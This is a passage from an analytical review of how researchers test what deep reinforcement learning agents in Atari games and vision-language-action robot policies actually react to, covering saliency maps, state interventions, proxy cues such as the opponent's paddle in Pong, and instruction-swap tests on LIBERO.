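| Semantics-preserving | yes | yes | no | mirroring the whole scene |
| Fat-hand | yes | yes | yes | teleporting the player |

The term "fat-hand" comes from earlier work on causal inference by Scheines, who also co-wrote the cholesterol example. It describes an experimenter who means to change one thing but clumsily changes others too.

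Blurring the edges of a tunnel is a distortion, because the tunnel is still open and the ball can still fly through it. The game could never have produced the blurred frame, so training never shaped the network's response to it, and the network may be responding to the blur itself. *ReShap* (2026) points out that masking has the same problem in newer methods that attribute a decision to separate input features. The opposite error is also possible, because masking an object may happen to give the network the same input as removing it from the game.

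The classification does not separate targeted interventions from clumsy ones. Semantics-preserving interventions test only invariance, so to test whether a policy is sensitive to a tunnel, an experimenter needs to remove the tunnel and leave everything else alone. This changes the pixels, the state and the concept, so it falls in the same row of the table as a clumsy manipulation.

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games, to intervene on the state. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that an experimenter can pause at any point, then export the state, edit it and resume the game. The games are not exact copies because the original source code wasn't available. Tosch and colleagues adjusted them until agents trained with three standard algorithms performed comparably on the original and rewritten versions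 of Breakout and Amidar.

### Does the agent aim at tunnels?

Atrey and colleagues propose a template for claims based on saliency maps:

*{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}*

Applied to the tunnel, this gives the claim that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. This claim predicts that if the tunnel is moved, both the saliency and the shots will follow it, whereas "the agent aims at tunnels" leaves open what would count against it.

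The researchers tested whether high saliency would follow the tunnel when the wall of bricks moved. Their agent had no recurrent memory and had trained for 40 million steps with A2C, a standard algorithm. They took a frame where the tunnel was salient and mirrored the wall, then mirrored the ball and paddle too. The saliency did not follow the tunnel in either case. They also shifted the wall sideways by various distances. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. They concluded that saliency depends heavily on location, so a tunnel that becomes salient as it forms may do so because of where it is.

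This rules out the general claim that any tunnel has the same effect on the map, but it does not rule out the narrower claim that the agent reacts to tunnels only where it usually digs them. The rules of Breakout are the same on both sides of the screen, but training does not force a network to treat the sides alike, and an agent that always digs on one side has no practice with tunnels on the other. In the terms of the door example, such a policy would split the designer's event into several. The mirror test detects the split but does not show what happens on the familiar side.

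The test also depends on the saliency method. If the map doesn't follow the tunnel, the policy may not treat the two tunnels alike, or the map may be a poor guide to what the policy does. Only the agent's shots could distinguish between these explanations.

Tosch and colleagues had measured the shots, with a different agent trained by an algorithm called PPO. For every brick in the wall, they removed all the other bricks in its column, which left a tunnel one brick short of complete. They recorded the median number of steps the agent took to clear that last brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should clear it quickly wherever the column is. This agent cleared the bricks in one central column very quickly, and those in the column to its left and a few at the upper left somewhat more slowly. The others all took about equally long. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the agent hit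 the ball to predictable places however the bricks were arranged.

This is better evidence against aiming than the saliency maps, because it concerns what the agent did. Unfamiliar boards alone probably don't explain the result, since the same agent coped with most ball launch angles, including ones it had probably never met in training. But the test covered only one agent and had no comparison with a full column. This agent might send the ball to the quick central column anyway.

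To make the claim refutable, an experimenter could compare the same column in three conditions. The column has one brick left in the first condition and is full in the second. In the third, the experimenter removes as many bricks as in the first but scatters the gaps so that no tunnel forms. The claim could then be that, from the same saved states, the policy sends the ball to the column at least twice as often in the first condition as in either of the others, for columns on both sides of the wall. If this held only on the left, the claim would fail, and the experimenter could propose a new one about left-hand tunnels and test it in new trials.

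### The displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover all the passages of a maze while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score display was often as salient as the player's own figure, although a human player has little use for it. The game is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same score at the same point of the route, and the policy could use the score to track its progress. They hypothesized that the agent uses the score to guide its movement across the board, and so follows similar paths from game to game.

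They manipulated the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 at intervals of 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at intervals of 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

For each manipulation, Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 games over the first 1,000 steps. The agent earned less reward under all four manipulations, by varying amounts, usually because it died early. However, the saliency of the score display changed over time in nearly the same way as in unaltered games. They conclude that saliency alone does not determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied quite different results.

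The experiment supports the original map more than this suggests. The map indicated that the score display mattered, and changing the display did change how well the agent played. This evidence of sensitivity comes from the game rather than from another heatmap. The map could not show how the display mattered. The policy might use the score to tell where it is on its route, or unfamiliar digits might disrupt it. Comparing the agent's paths with the displayed numbers would help decide between these explanations. If an experimenter displayed the score normally seen at a later stage of the route, an agent that uses the score as a guide should make the turns for that stage.

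Atrey and colleagues also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For object saliency the coefficients were 0.274 for resetting, 0.142 for random numbers, 0.041 for the fixed score and 0.119 for the falling score. They write that all but one of these are statistically insignificant, but in their detailed results only the coefficient for the fixed score is insignificant. Neither version should carry much weight, because the p-values match those for 1,000 independent observations, while successive steps of a game are closely related. Atrey and colleagues also set saliency to zero after an early death and held the reward at its last value, which could produce some correlation by itself. The correlations are weak in any case, since even the largest, 0.274, corresponds to less than 8 percent of the variance.

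### Nearby enemies in Amidar

The last hypothesis was that enemies are salient because the agent has learned to identify those close to it, which lets it avoid them. When Atrey and colleagues looked at the maps, enemies seemed to light up as they approached the agent.

They first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play, along with each of the five enemies' saliency and distance from the player. Then they intervened, moving salient enemies nearer to the player or farther away at each step and computing the saliency again. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency for two of the methods. A negative number means nearer enemies were more salient.

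| Enemy | Object saliency, ordinary play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blur saliency, ordinary play | Blur saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for about −0.03, because the p-value printed with it is 0.35.)

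Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for any method, which is too strong a claim for the blurring method. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were near, and all five correlations were statistically significant, so the visual impression had some basis. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the pattern disappeared for all except enemy 1, where it was weaker, and one such result among ten tests is thin evidence. A plausible explanation is that close encounters happened in parts of the maze, or at stages of the game, where enemies were more salient for another reason.

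However, the experiment did not measure avoidance. An agent could turn away from every approaching enemy even if the enemies' brightness on the map stayed the same. Testing for avoidance requires moving an enemy and letting the game continue, which is difficult. Tosch and colleagues concluded from observation that the enemies move in fixed loops, probably read from a stored table of positions. An enemy placed next to the player jumps back to its table position at the next step, so the event "an enemy is near" lasts for a single frame.

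Tosch and colleagues therefore changed the rule by which enemies move. Enemies could follow the stored table, follow the movement rule that players usually describe for Amidar, turn at random at junctions, or chase the player on sight. Tosch and colleagues also started some games with all the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well in those games, but it was using up its jumps early, and jumps let the player pass enemies. When they disabled jumping, the agent died quickly under every rule except the stored table it had trained with. They suggest that agents had memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies.

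If every enemy follows the same loop in every game, a policy can look as though it reacts to nearby enemies when it is only following a fixed route that happens to miss them. An experimenter can distinguish such a route from a reaction only by changing how the enemies move.

The approach is harder to apply to recurrent agents, as Atrey and colleagues acknowledge. If an experimenter moves an enemy at step 100 and again at step 101, a recurrent network still has a trace of the first move in memory during the second trial, so the trials interfere with one another. Restoring the network's memory along with the game state before each trial would remove the interference, but the memory would still record an enemy on the left while the new frame shows it on the right, which never happens in a real game. A cleaner test would edit the state earlier and let the game run on, so that the memory forms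 from consistent frames. The agents behind the "tunneling mode" claim were recurrent, so the Breakout results above, which came from agents without memory, do not directly refute it.

### Saliency research in 2025 and 2026

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond most directly in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up saliency over labelled objects, such as the ball or the bricks, average it over 50 inputs and follow these averages through training. In Breakout, agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN had about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks, against about 20 percent for A2C and PPO. To check the averages against behaviour, they changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the score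 display and the wall above, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

This meets much of the objection, since the maps led to a prediction about play that could have failed, and the score display served as a control. But the result concerns the colour of the bricks. A policy that recognised bricks as objects would still work after a change of colour, so the failure suggests that DQN agents rely on particular pixel values. The A2C and PPO agents may have kept working because they recognise bricks in any colour or because they hardly use them, and the test doesn't distinguish these. Beylier and colleagues went further in a modified Pong with two balls, where they measured which ball the agents chose to play and swapped the colours as a check. They acknowledge that their labelled objects can obscure relations such as distance, which a claim about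 nearby enemies depends on.

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), Zuo, Khan and colleagues train a second network to produce a map for each possible action. When they replace everything outside the highlighted regions with background, the Seaquest agent chooses the same action as on the full screen in 99.6 percent of cases, against 44.6 percent for the blurring method. The high figure is partly expected, because the second network was trained for nearly this purpose, and it does not show what the agent distinguishes within the regions. In one example, they erase a shark behind the submarine and the agent stops firing. This shows an effect on an action, but the edit is still to pixels, and the example is a single frame. They also showed maps to 63 people, and over 89 percent found them helpful for understanding the agent, though an explanation that people find helpful can still be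 wrong.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that saliency maps for Atari agents still have no ground truth to be checked against. They rebuilt the console in software so that gradient-based methods can run on it, and its memory and screens are identical to an established emulator's on 64 games. Because every step of the console is known, researchers could test whether an attribution method finds the true cause of a pixel. A method that passed would deserve more trust, but researchers would still not know how a trained policy works.

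Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) come closest to what Atrey and colleagues recommended, without using saliency maps. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, they edit the state of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They expect the network to estimate a higher reward for a state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe than for the same state with only one of them or neither. They leave out states in which the agent could craft the missing pickaxe. The expected order held in 95.6 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent if the four estimates were in random order. A network that only associated diamonds with reward would not produce this pattern.

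These results concern the agent's estimates of future reward, but its actions come from the policy. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions as separate things to explain, and a feature can influence one without the others. The Crafter agent collected a diamond in only 35 percent of its games. To support the claim that it reacts to a diamond it can collect, one would make the same edits and record whether it walks towards the diamond.

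## Pong: reacting to the ball or to the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down opposite sides of the screen to return a ball. The trained agent controls the right paddle, and the game's program controls the left. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so the agent's score (its points minus the opponent's) lies between −21 and 21. An agent with a score of 19 must have information about where the ball is, but it could be reacting to the ball itself or to the opponent's paddle, whose position also indicates where the ball is.

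### A paddle that follows the ball

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, write that the opponent's paddle moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the paddle follows the ball with a small delay and that the correlation between their heights is above 0.99. At a correlation of 0.99, the paddle's height accounts for about 98 percent (0.99²) of the variation in the ball's height.

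In ordinary play, a policy that lines its paddle up with the opponent's will therefore do almost the same thing as one that lines it up with the ball. The two should differ mainly just after the ball bounces off the top or bottom wall, before the opponent has caught up with it.

The opponent's paddle may even be the easier cue. The ball flickers on the screen, which Delfosse and colleagues suggest makes the paddle more reliable. This explanation fits agents that play from the screen better than it fits their own agents, which received object positions from the console's memory.

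### From heatmaps to decision trees

Greydanus and colleagues had already applied their saliency maps to a Pong agent that won over 95 percent of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfit to this opponent. From watching it play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the maps showed that as the ball approached, hardly anything was salient except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". After the kill shot, all the saliency was on the ball, although neither paddle could affect the result any longer.

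The maps support this conclusion only weakly, partly because low saliency is ambiguous for a recurrent agent like this one. Whether the agent has overfit to its opponent also depends on how it would play against a different one, and the maps came from games against the usual opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues instead built agents called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed functions then compute relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to play from these values, and another algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action.

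In one Pong situation, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles. This led the researchers to examine the opponent's movement, and they found that it follows the ball closely. They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, a variation they call NoEnemy. Both the SCoBots and the agents that play from the screen dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the screen agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing Pong.

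When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects, the resulting agents could play both Pong and NoEnemy. Without the opponent on the list, the input is the same in both games, so success in one guaranteed success in the other. The more informative result is that these agents could play at all, which shows that the positions of the ball and the agent's own paddle are enough to win. The original SCoBots therefore had the information they needed to play without relying on the opponent.

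### Freezing the opponent

Making the opponent invisible produces screens that never occur in the normal game. Blüml and colleagues ran a better test as part of HackAtari, a collection of over 200 modified Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so their program instead overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs.

In the LazyEnemy variation, the program checks the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. While the ball is moving towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent returns the ball and then moves as usual. Every object stays visible and the ball behaves as before. The game should be slightly easier, if anything, because the opponent starts moving late.

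The table gives scores for frozen policies that six algorithms trained to play from the screen, for one agent that receives object masks, and for people. The scores are averages that leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The last column applies Blüml and colleagues' formula for performance change, which measures scores relative to the random-play score (−20.6 in both versions).

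| Player | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy | Change relative to random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 [17, 19] | −15 [−17, −12] | −86% |
| C51 | 5 [4, 6] | −13 [−15, −8] | −70% |
| PPO | 18 [14, 19] | −15 [−17, −13] | −85% |
| i-DQN | 19 [19, 20] | −18 [−19, −17] | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 [18, 20] | −16 [−18, −12] | −89% |
| IMPALA | 9 [7, 11] | 6 [1, 10] | −10% |
| PPO with object masks | 18 [18, 19] | 12 [10, 15] | −16% |
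| People | −15.2 [−18, −10] | −12.2 [−17, −6] | +55% |

Five of the six screen agents went from winning to losing heavily. The DQN agent, for example, normally won by about 21 points to 2 but now lost by about 21 to 6. In all these games the console had a 25 percent chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action, so the agents could not have reached their normal scores by replaying a memorised sequence. A policy can evidently depend on the opponent's behaviour without using the kind of fixed routine that Greydanus and colleagues proposed.

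IMPALA lost only three points, and its intervals overlap. It started as a weaker player, but C51 was weaker still and lost 18 points. The PPO agent with object masks lost 6 points, compared with 33 for the PPO screen agent, even though the masks still include the opponent. Training on Pong therefore doesn't always produce a policy that needs the opponent to move. Blüml and colleagues write that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts whatever the algorithm, but their own IMPALA result for Pong does not support this.

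### Total and direct effects

Causal inference has a distinction that explains why "the agent reacts to the ball" can be both true and false. Let f(b, o) be the height to which the agent steers its paddle when the ball is at height b and the opponent at height o. Let g(b) be the height to which the opponent moves when the ball is at b. If an experimenter moves the ball from b to b′, the total effect on the agent includes whatever happens because the opponent follows:

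total effect = f(b′, g(b′)) − f(b, g(b))

The direct effect is what remains when the experimenter holds the opponent at a fixed height o:

direct effect = f(b′, o) − f(b, o)

Suppose a hypothetical policy steers the agent's paddle to 0.1b + 0.9o, where b is the ball's vertical position and o is the opponent's. For simplicity, suppose also that the opponent follows the ball perfectly, so o = b. If the ball moves down 30 pixels in the normal game, the opponent does too, and the agent's paddle moves 3 + 27 = 30 pixels. If the opponent is held still, the agent's paddle moves only 3. A second policy, which steers to 0.9b + 0.1o, also moves the paddle 30 pixels in the normal game, but moves it 27 when the opponent is held still. Ordinary play can't distinguish the two policies, because both steer exactly to the ball whenever o equals b.

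LazyEnemy separates the two policies. If the ball arrives D pixels away from the frozen opponent's height, the first policy's paddle is off by 0.9D and the second's by 0.1D. If a paddle reaches 8 pixels to either side of its centre, the first policy misses when D is more than about 9 pixels, and the second only when D is more than 80. The scores would be very different, but they would not reveal the weights because they depend only on hits and misses, so IMPALA's small loss does not show that its policy ignores the opponent.

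Saying that a policy like the first one "reacts to the ball" is true if it refers to the ball's total effect on the policy's actions, but nearly false if it refers to the direct effect. The total effect is enough to predict the next game against the same built-in opponent. Predicting a game against a person requires the direct effect, because a person may stand still while the ball is on the other side. Sensitivity, as the first section defined it, is a direct effect because the experimenter must hold everything else fixed.

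The claim about the agent's reaction does not specify whether the opponent's paddle may follow the ball when it moves. The instruction "move the ball" is clear, unlike "set the total to medium" in the total cholesterol example, which left open how the doctor should do it.

One simulation could measure both the direct and the total effect. An experimenter would restore a saved state, move the ball 20 pixels down and let the game run. The opponent needs some time to catch up, so the agent's first few actions would mostly reflect the direct effect, while the agent's later position would mostly reflect the total effect. Many agents receive the last four frames at once, and for these the experimenter would have to move the ball in all four frames to avoid an impossible jump.

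### Does a lower score show a proxy cue?

The agents had never met an opponent that stands still while the ball approaches, and neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so the low scores may show only that the input was unfamiliar. Blüml and colleagues reply that their variations are simplifications that people handle easily. A lower score in a harder game could mean that the player is bad at adapting, but they argue that an agent whose score falls when the game becomes easier had been choosing its actions for the wrong reasons.

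To support this, they tested the agents on 32 variations of 17 games. They also recruited about 130 people online to test one variation of each of 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variation for 15. People did better on the variation in 13 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

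In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. With all the cars stopped, people's average score rose from 18 to 36, while the DQN agent's fell from 27 to 0. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other screen agents did worse. But IMPALA's average over all the variations stayed above the level of expert human players. The paper credits this to the network's architecture in one place and to the training algorithm in another, and no experiment separates the two. Agents that receive objects instead of pixels generally lost less performance. SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, about 20 percent, and lost less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games.

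The reply deals well with the suggestion that the variations are simply harder, but it is much less convincing about unfamiliar input, because what is unfamiliar to a network may be trivial to a person. In Boxing, Blüml and colleagues changed the colour of the player's own boxer to red and left the rules alone. The PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1, a collapse as dramatic as the one in LazyEnemy, while people did about as well as before. The network had come to depend on a colour, not on a second object that stood in for the boxer. Both failures can reasonably be called shortcuts, but the word then no longer identifies what the agent was reacting to.

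Some of the lower scores have another explanation. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, and Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys. The simplified version removes the monkeys. An agent that scores nothing there has lost its source of points, but it may have recognised every monkey correctly in the original game.

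The human comparison is also weak for Pong itself. People improved by three points, which is 55 percent only because they started close to the level of random play, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People could also keep learning during the test, whereas the agents' policies were frozen. In absolute terms, the DQN agent's score on LazyEnemy (−15) was not far below the people's (−12), so it had dropped to roughly a beginner's level.

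The evidence that the agents use a proxy cue in Pong is still stronger than the scores alone, because the decision tree pointed to the opponent's paddle before anyone hid or froze it. But the scores don't show the direction of the agents' mistakes. A policy that follows the opponent should move its paddle near the frozen opponent's height, whereas a network merely disrupted by unfamiliar input could leave its paddle anywhere.

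To find out, an experimenter could freeze the opponent at a random height each time the ball approaches and record where the agent's paddle is when the ball arrives. The experimenter might predict that the paddle will be closer to the opponent's height than to the ball's in at least 80 percent of the approaches where those heights are far apart. As a control, the experimenter could freeze the opponent at the height where the ball will arrive. The motionless opponent would be just as unfamiliar, but a policy that follows it should return the ball.

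### Policies with named variables

When a policy is written as readable rules, one can check some of this without running the game. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) prints a complete SCoBots tree for Pong as an example of a policy that is fully transparent but too large to understand easily. The tree's variables are the current and previous-step positions of the ball and the two paddles, and the differences between these positions.

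The tree contains 31 tests, of which 26 involve the ball and only 5 involve the opponent. This policy clearly doesn't ignore the ball, although Delfosse and colleagues suggested, based on the one situation they showed, that their agent largely did. But the number of tests is a poor measure of influence, because one of the five opponent tests leads to the same action whatever its result, while another comes second in the tree and applies whenever the ball isn't far to the right.

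In one branch, the opponent's movement alone determines whether the agent moves up or down. This branch applies when the ball is far to the right, near the agent's paddle, and that paddle is not well above the ball. The agent moves down if the opponent has just moved down quickly, and up otherwise. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stays still while the ball approaches, so the agent always moves up in this branch.

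Other tests don't correspond to anything a person would call an event. One subtracts the opponent's vertical position from the ball's horizontal position and checks whether the result is below −1.46. Both variables are easy to name, but the condition has no obvious meaning in the game. It presumably helped in training because the ball and the opponent move in regular patterns.

Emunds and colleagues also print a Pong policy from a method called INSIGHT. It uses formulas to compute a value for each action from the positions of objects in the last four frames. In one formula for moving down, the largest coefficient on the opponent's vertical position has a magnitude of 2.8, while no coefficient on the ball's position has a magnitude above 0.15. One formula for moving up doesn't include the ball. If the positions are on similar scales, this policy depends on the opponent much more than the SCoBots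 tree does. However, the coefficients for different frames partly cancel, so the policy may respond more to the opponent's movement than to its vertical position.

A policy's list of variables also limits which claims about it can be true. We know without an experiment that the SCoBots whose list omits the opponent cannot react to it directly. The opponent still affects them indirectly, because it determines where the ball comes from. Networks that play from the screen have no such list, although researchers have reduced some recurrent Pong policies to small automata, which a later section describes.

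## Robot policies: reacting to an instruction or to the scene

In ordinary games of Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, so you can't tell from the score which of them an agent uses. Robot policies that take written instructions raise the same problem, because in much of their training each instruction is paired with its own scene.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned to relate pictures to text, and train it further on recordings of a robot arm doing tasks. The network learns to reproduce the recorded movements, usually without a reward.

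Researchers mostly compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it for research on robots that keep learning new tasks. VLA papers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks. In the Object suite, the arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. In Spatial, it picks up a black bowl from the place the instruction describes and puts it on a plate. Goal has different tasks in one scene, and Long has tasks with more steps. Many models succeed in over 90 percent of trials, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions.

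Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, note that outside Goal the layout of the scene usually identifies the task. They write this as H(T | s) ≈ 0, meaning that the scene s leaves hardly any uncertainty about the task T. A policy can then do well without instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model that received only images and succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another benchmark, compared with 47.8 percent with instructions.

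### Two scenes and two instructions

Suppose a table has four places for groceries: left, right, front and back. In scene A, the soup is on the left and the milk on the right. In scene B, the milk is at the front and the soup at the back. Other items fill the remaining places. The demonstrations pair scene A with "pick up the soup" and scene B with "pick up the milk". At least three rules fit them:

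- Scene rule: go where the arm went in this scene during training.
- Training-place rule: go where the named object stood during training.
- Search rule: find the named object in the image and go there.

| Scene and instruction | In training? | Scene rule | Training-place rule | Search rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "soup" | yes | left | left | left |
| B, "milk" | yes | front | front | front |
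| A, "milk" | no | left | front | right |
| B, "soup" | no | front | left | back |

All three rules score perfectly on a benchmark that tests only the first two rows. More demonstrations of the same two pairings don't help either, since every rule fits those too. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of LIBERO's demonstrations used in training from 25 to 100 percent, success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks.

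The crossed pairings in the last two rows distinguish the rules. If an experimenter keeps scene A and changes "soup" to "milk", a policy with the scene rule still goes left, so the change of instruction is not an event for it. A policy with the training-place rule responds to the change by going to the front, but it picks up whatever stands there. Both policies score zero, so the experimenter has to record where the arm goes to tell them apart.

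Moving an object is a weaker test, because if we swap the soup with another item in scene A and keep the instruction the same, both faulty rules send the arm to the left.

### The first results from LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Zhou and colleagues tested three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) with 50 trials per task. They changed one thing at a time: the object's appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. The table gives success rates in percent for the Object suite, averaged from the published scores for each task. A few of these averages differ from the ones printed in the paper.

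| Model | Original | Appearance | Position | Rewording | New task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 99 | 98 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 98 | 94 | 2 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| π0.5 | 98 | 98 | 17 | 96 | 1 | 73 |

An average can be far from the score on every individual task. In the Goal suite, π0.5 averaged 38 percent when objects moved, but it scored 88 to 98 percent on four tasks and zero on the other six.

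Zhou and colleagues also replaced the instruction about the salad dressing with "xxx", and the arm still put the dressing in the basket. When they put alphabet soup in the dressing's place, the arm picked up the soup. They conclude that the models recall fixed movements and ignore what the instruction means. These two tests are examples from a single task, though, and a policy that uses instructions in other scenes could produce the same results.

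Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Rewording | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
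| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 |

Rewording the instructions caused the second-smallest average loss, 25 points, and Fei and colleagues suspected that the models weren't using them. When they blanked the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when asked for the butter.

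For OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite, this is good evidence that the instruction has little effect. But Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all the models ignore instructions, which contradicts their table. Rewording the instruction would not affect a policy that ignored it, but OpenVLA lost 50 points and π0 lost 33. They also write that blank instructions clearly hurt OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite. This is surprising because a policy cannot determine from the scene which of the ten tasks in the Goal suite to do.

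### Reruns in 2026

Some of the most dramatic zeros in LIBERO-PRO did not hold up. Chen and colleagues corrected the way the benchmark's software delivers instructions and ran the official π0.5 model again:

| Suite | Position, 2025 | Position, 2026 | New task, 2025 | New task, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 20 | 46.6 | 1 | 53.0 |
| Object | 17 | 18.2 | 1 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 38 | 34.2 | 2 | 21.2 |
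| Long | 8 | 9.4 | 1 | 17.0 |

When the objects moved but the instruction stayed the same, the two sets of results agree closely in three of the four suites, but the scores for new tasks rose in every suite. This suggests that in 2025 the new instructions often didn't reach the model properly, although other differences between the runs may have contributed. A policy can't respond to an instruction it doesn't receive, just as the agent far from the door couldn't respond to its opening.

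A third group (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that π0.5 averaged 29.6 percent on new tasks across Spatial, Object and Goal, close to the 28.4 percent average for those suites in Chen and colleagues' rerun. π0, which had scored zero in 2025, reached 24.7 percent in the new study.

These scores are still far below the 97 percent that π0.5 reaches on the original tasks. Other recent work supports the general criticism. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five benchmarks for four faults, including whether a policy can succeed through a shortcut. LIBERO failed several checks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor that also changes conditions while the robot is working, again found large weaknesses in policies that score high on the standard tests.

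### Where the arm goes in the crossed pairings

Zhang and colleagues ran nearly the test that the table of scenes and instructions calls for. They took five scenes from the Object suite and gave each one an instruction that the models had learned in another scene. They recorded which place the gripper was at when it first closed:

| Model | Trials | Place of the scene's own task | Named object's training place | Named object | Elsewhere |
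|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA followed the scene rule in every trial, while π0 followed the training-place rule in 98 percent of trials. Success rates would have made all six models look the same, because almost no trial ended at the requested object. In these scenes, π0 reacts to the instruction in the sense that a different instruction sends the arm somewhere else, but OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA do not. None of the six reacts in the stronger sense of moving the arm to the object that the instruction names.

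### What a low score can hide

In 100 trials, OpenVLA-OFT's arm went to the same place whatever the instruction, which suggests that the policy does not register a change of instruction. This finding is limited to scenes that had only one task in training. OpenVLA-OFT's reported average over the four suites is 96.8 percent, so its success rate on Goal must be at least 87 percent. The ten Goal tasks share a scene, so a policy can't reach that rate without using the instruction.

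Evidence from inside the network can't replace a test of behaviour here. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that researchers could recover the newly requested target from the internal activity of several robot policies, yet the arm often went for the old one. If the new instruction never changes the movements, the policy treats the two instructions alike by the definition in the first section, even though the network encodes the difference.

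*The policy registers the change but doesn't carry out the new task.* Chen and colleagues compared 381 trials of π0.5 under changed conditions with the movements in its training data. The arm performed the scene's original task in 52 percent of trials and another task from its training data in 15 percent. A few trials mixed the two, bringing the total for familiar behaviour to 69 percent. The arm followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27 percent and moved without a coherent aim in only 4 percent. Familiar behaviour was still more or less valid under two of the changes, and excluding trials with those changes raises its share to 87 percent.

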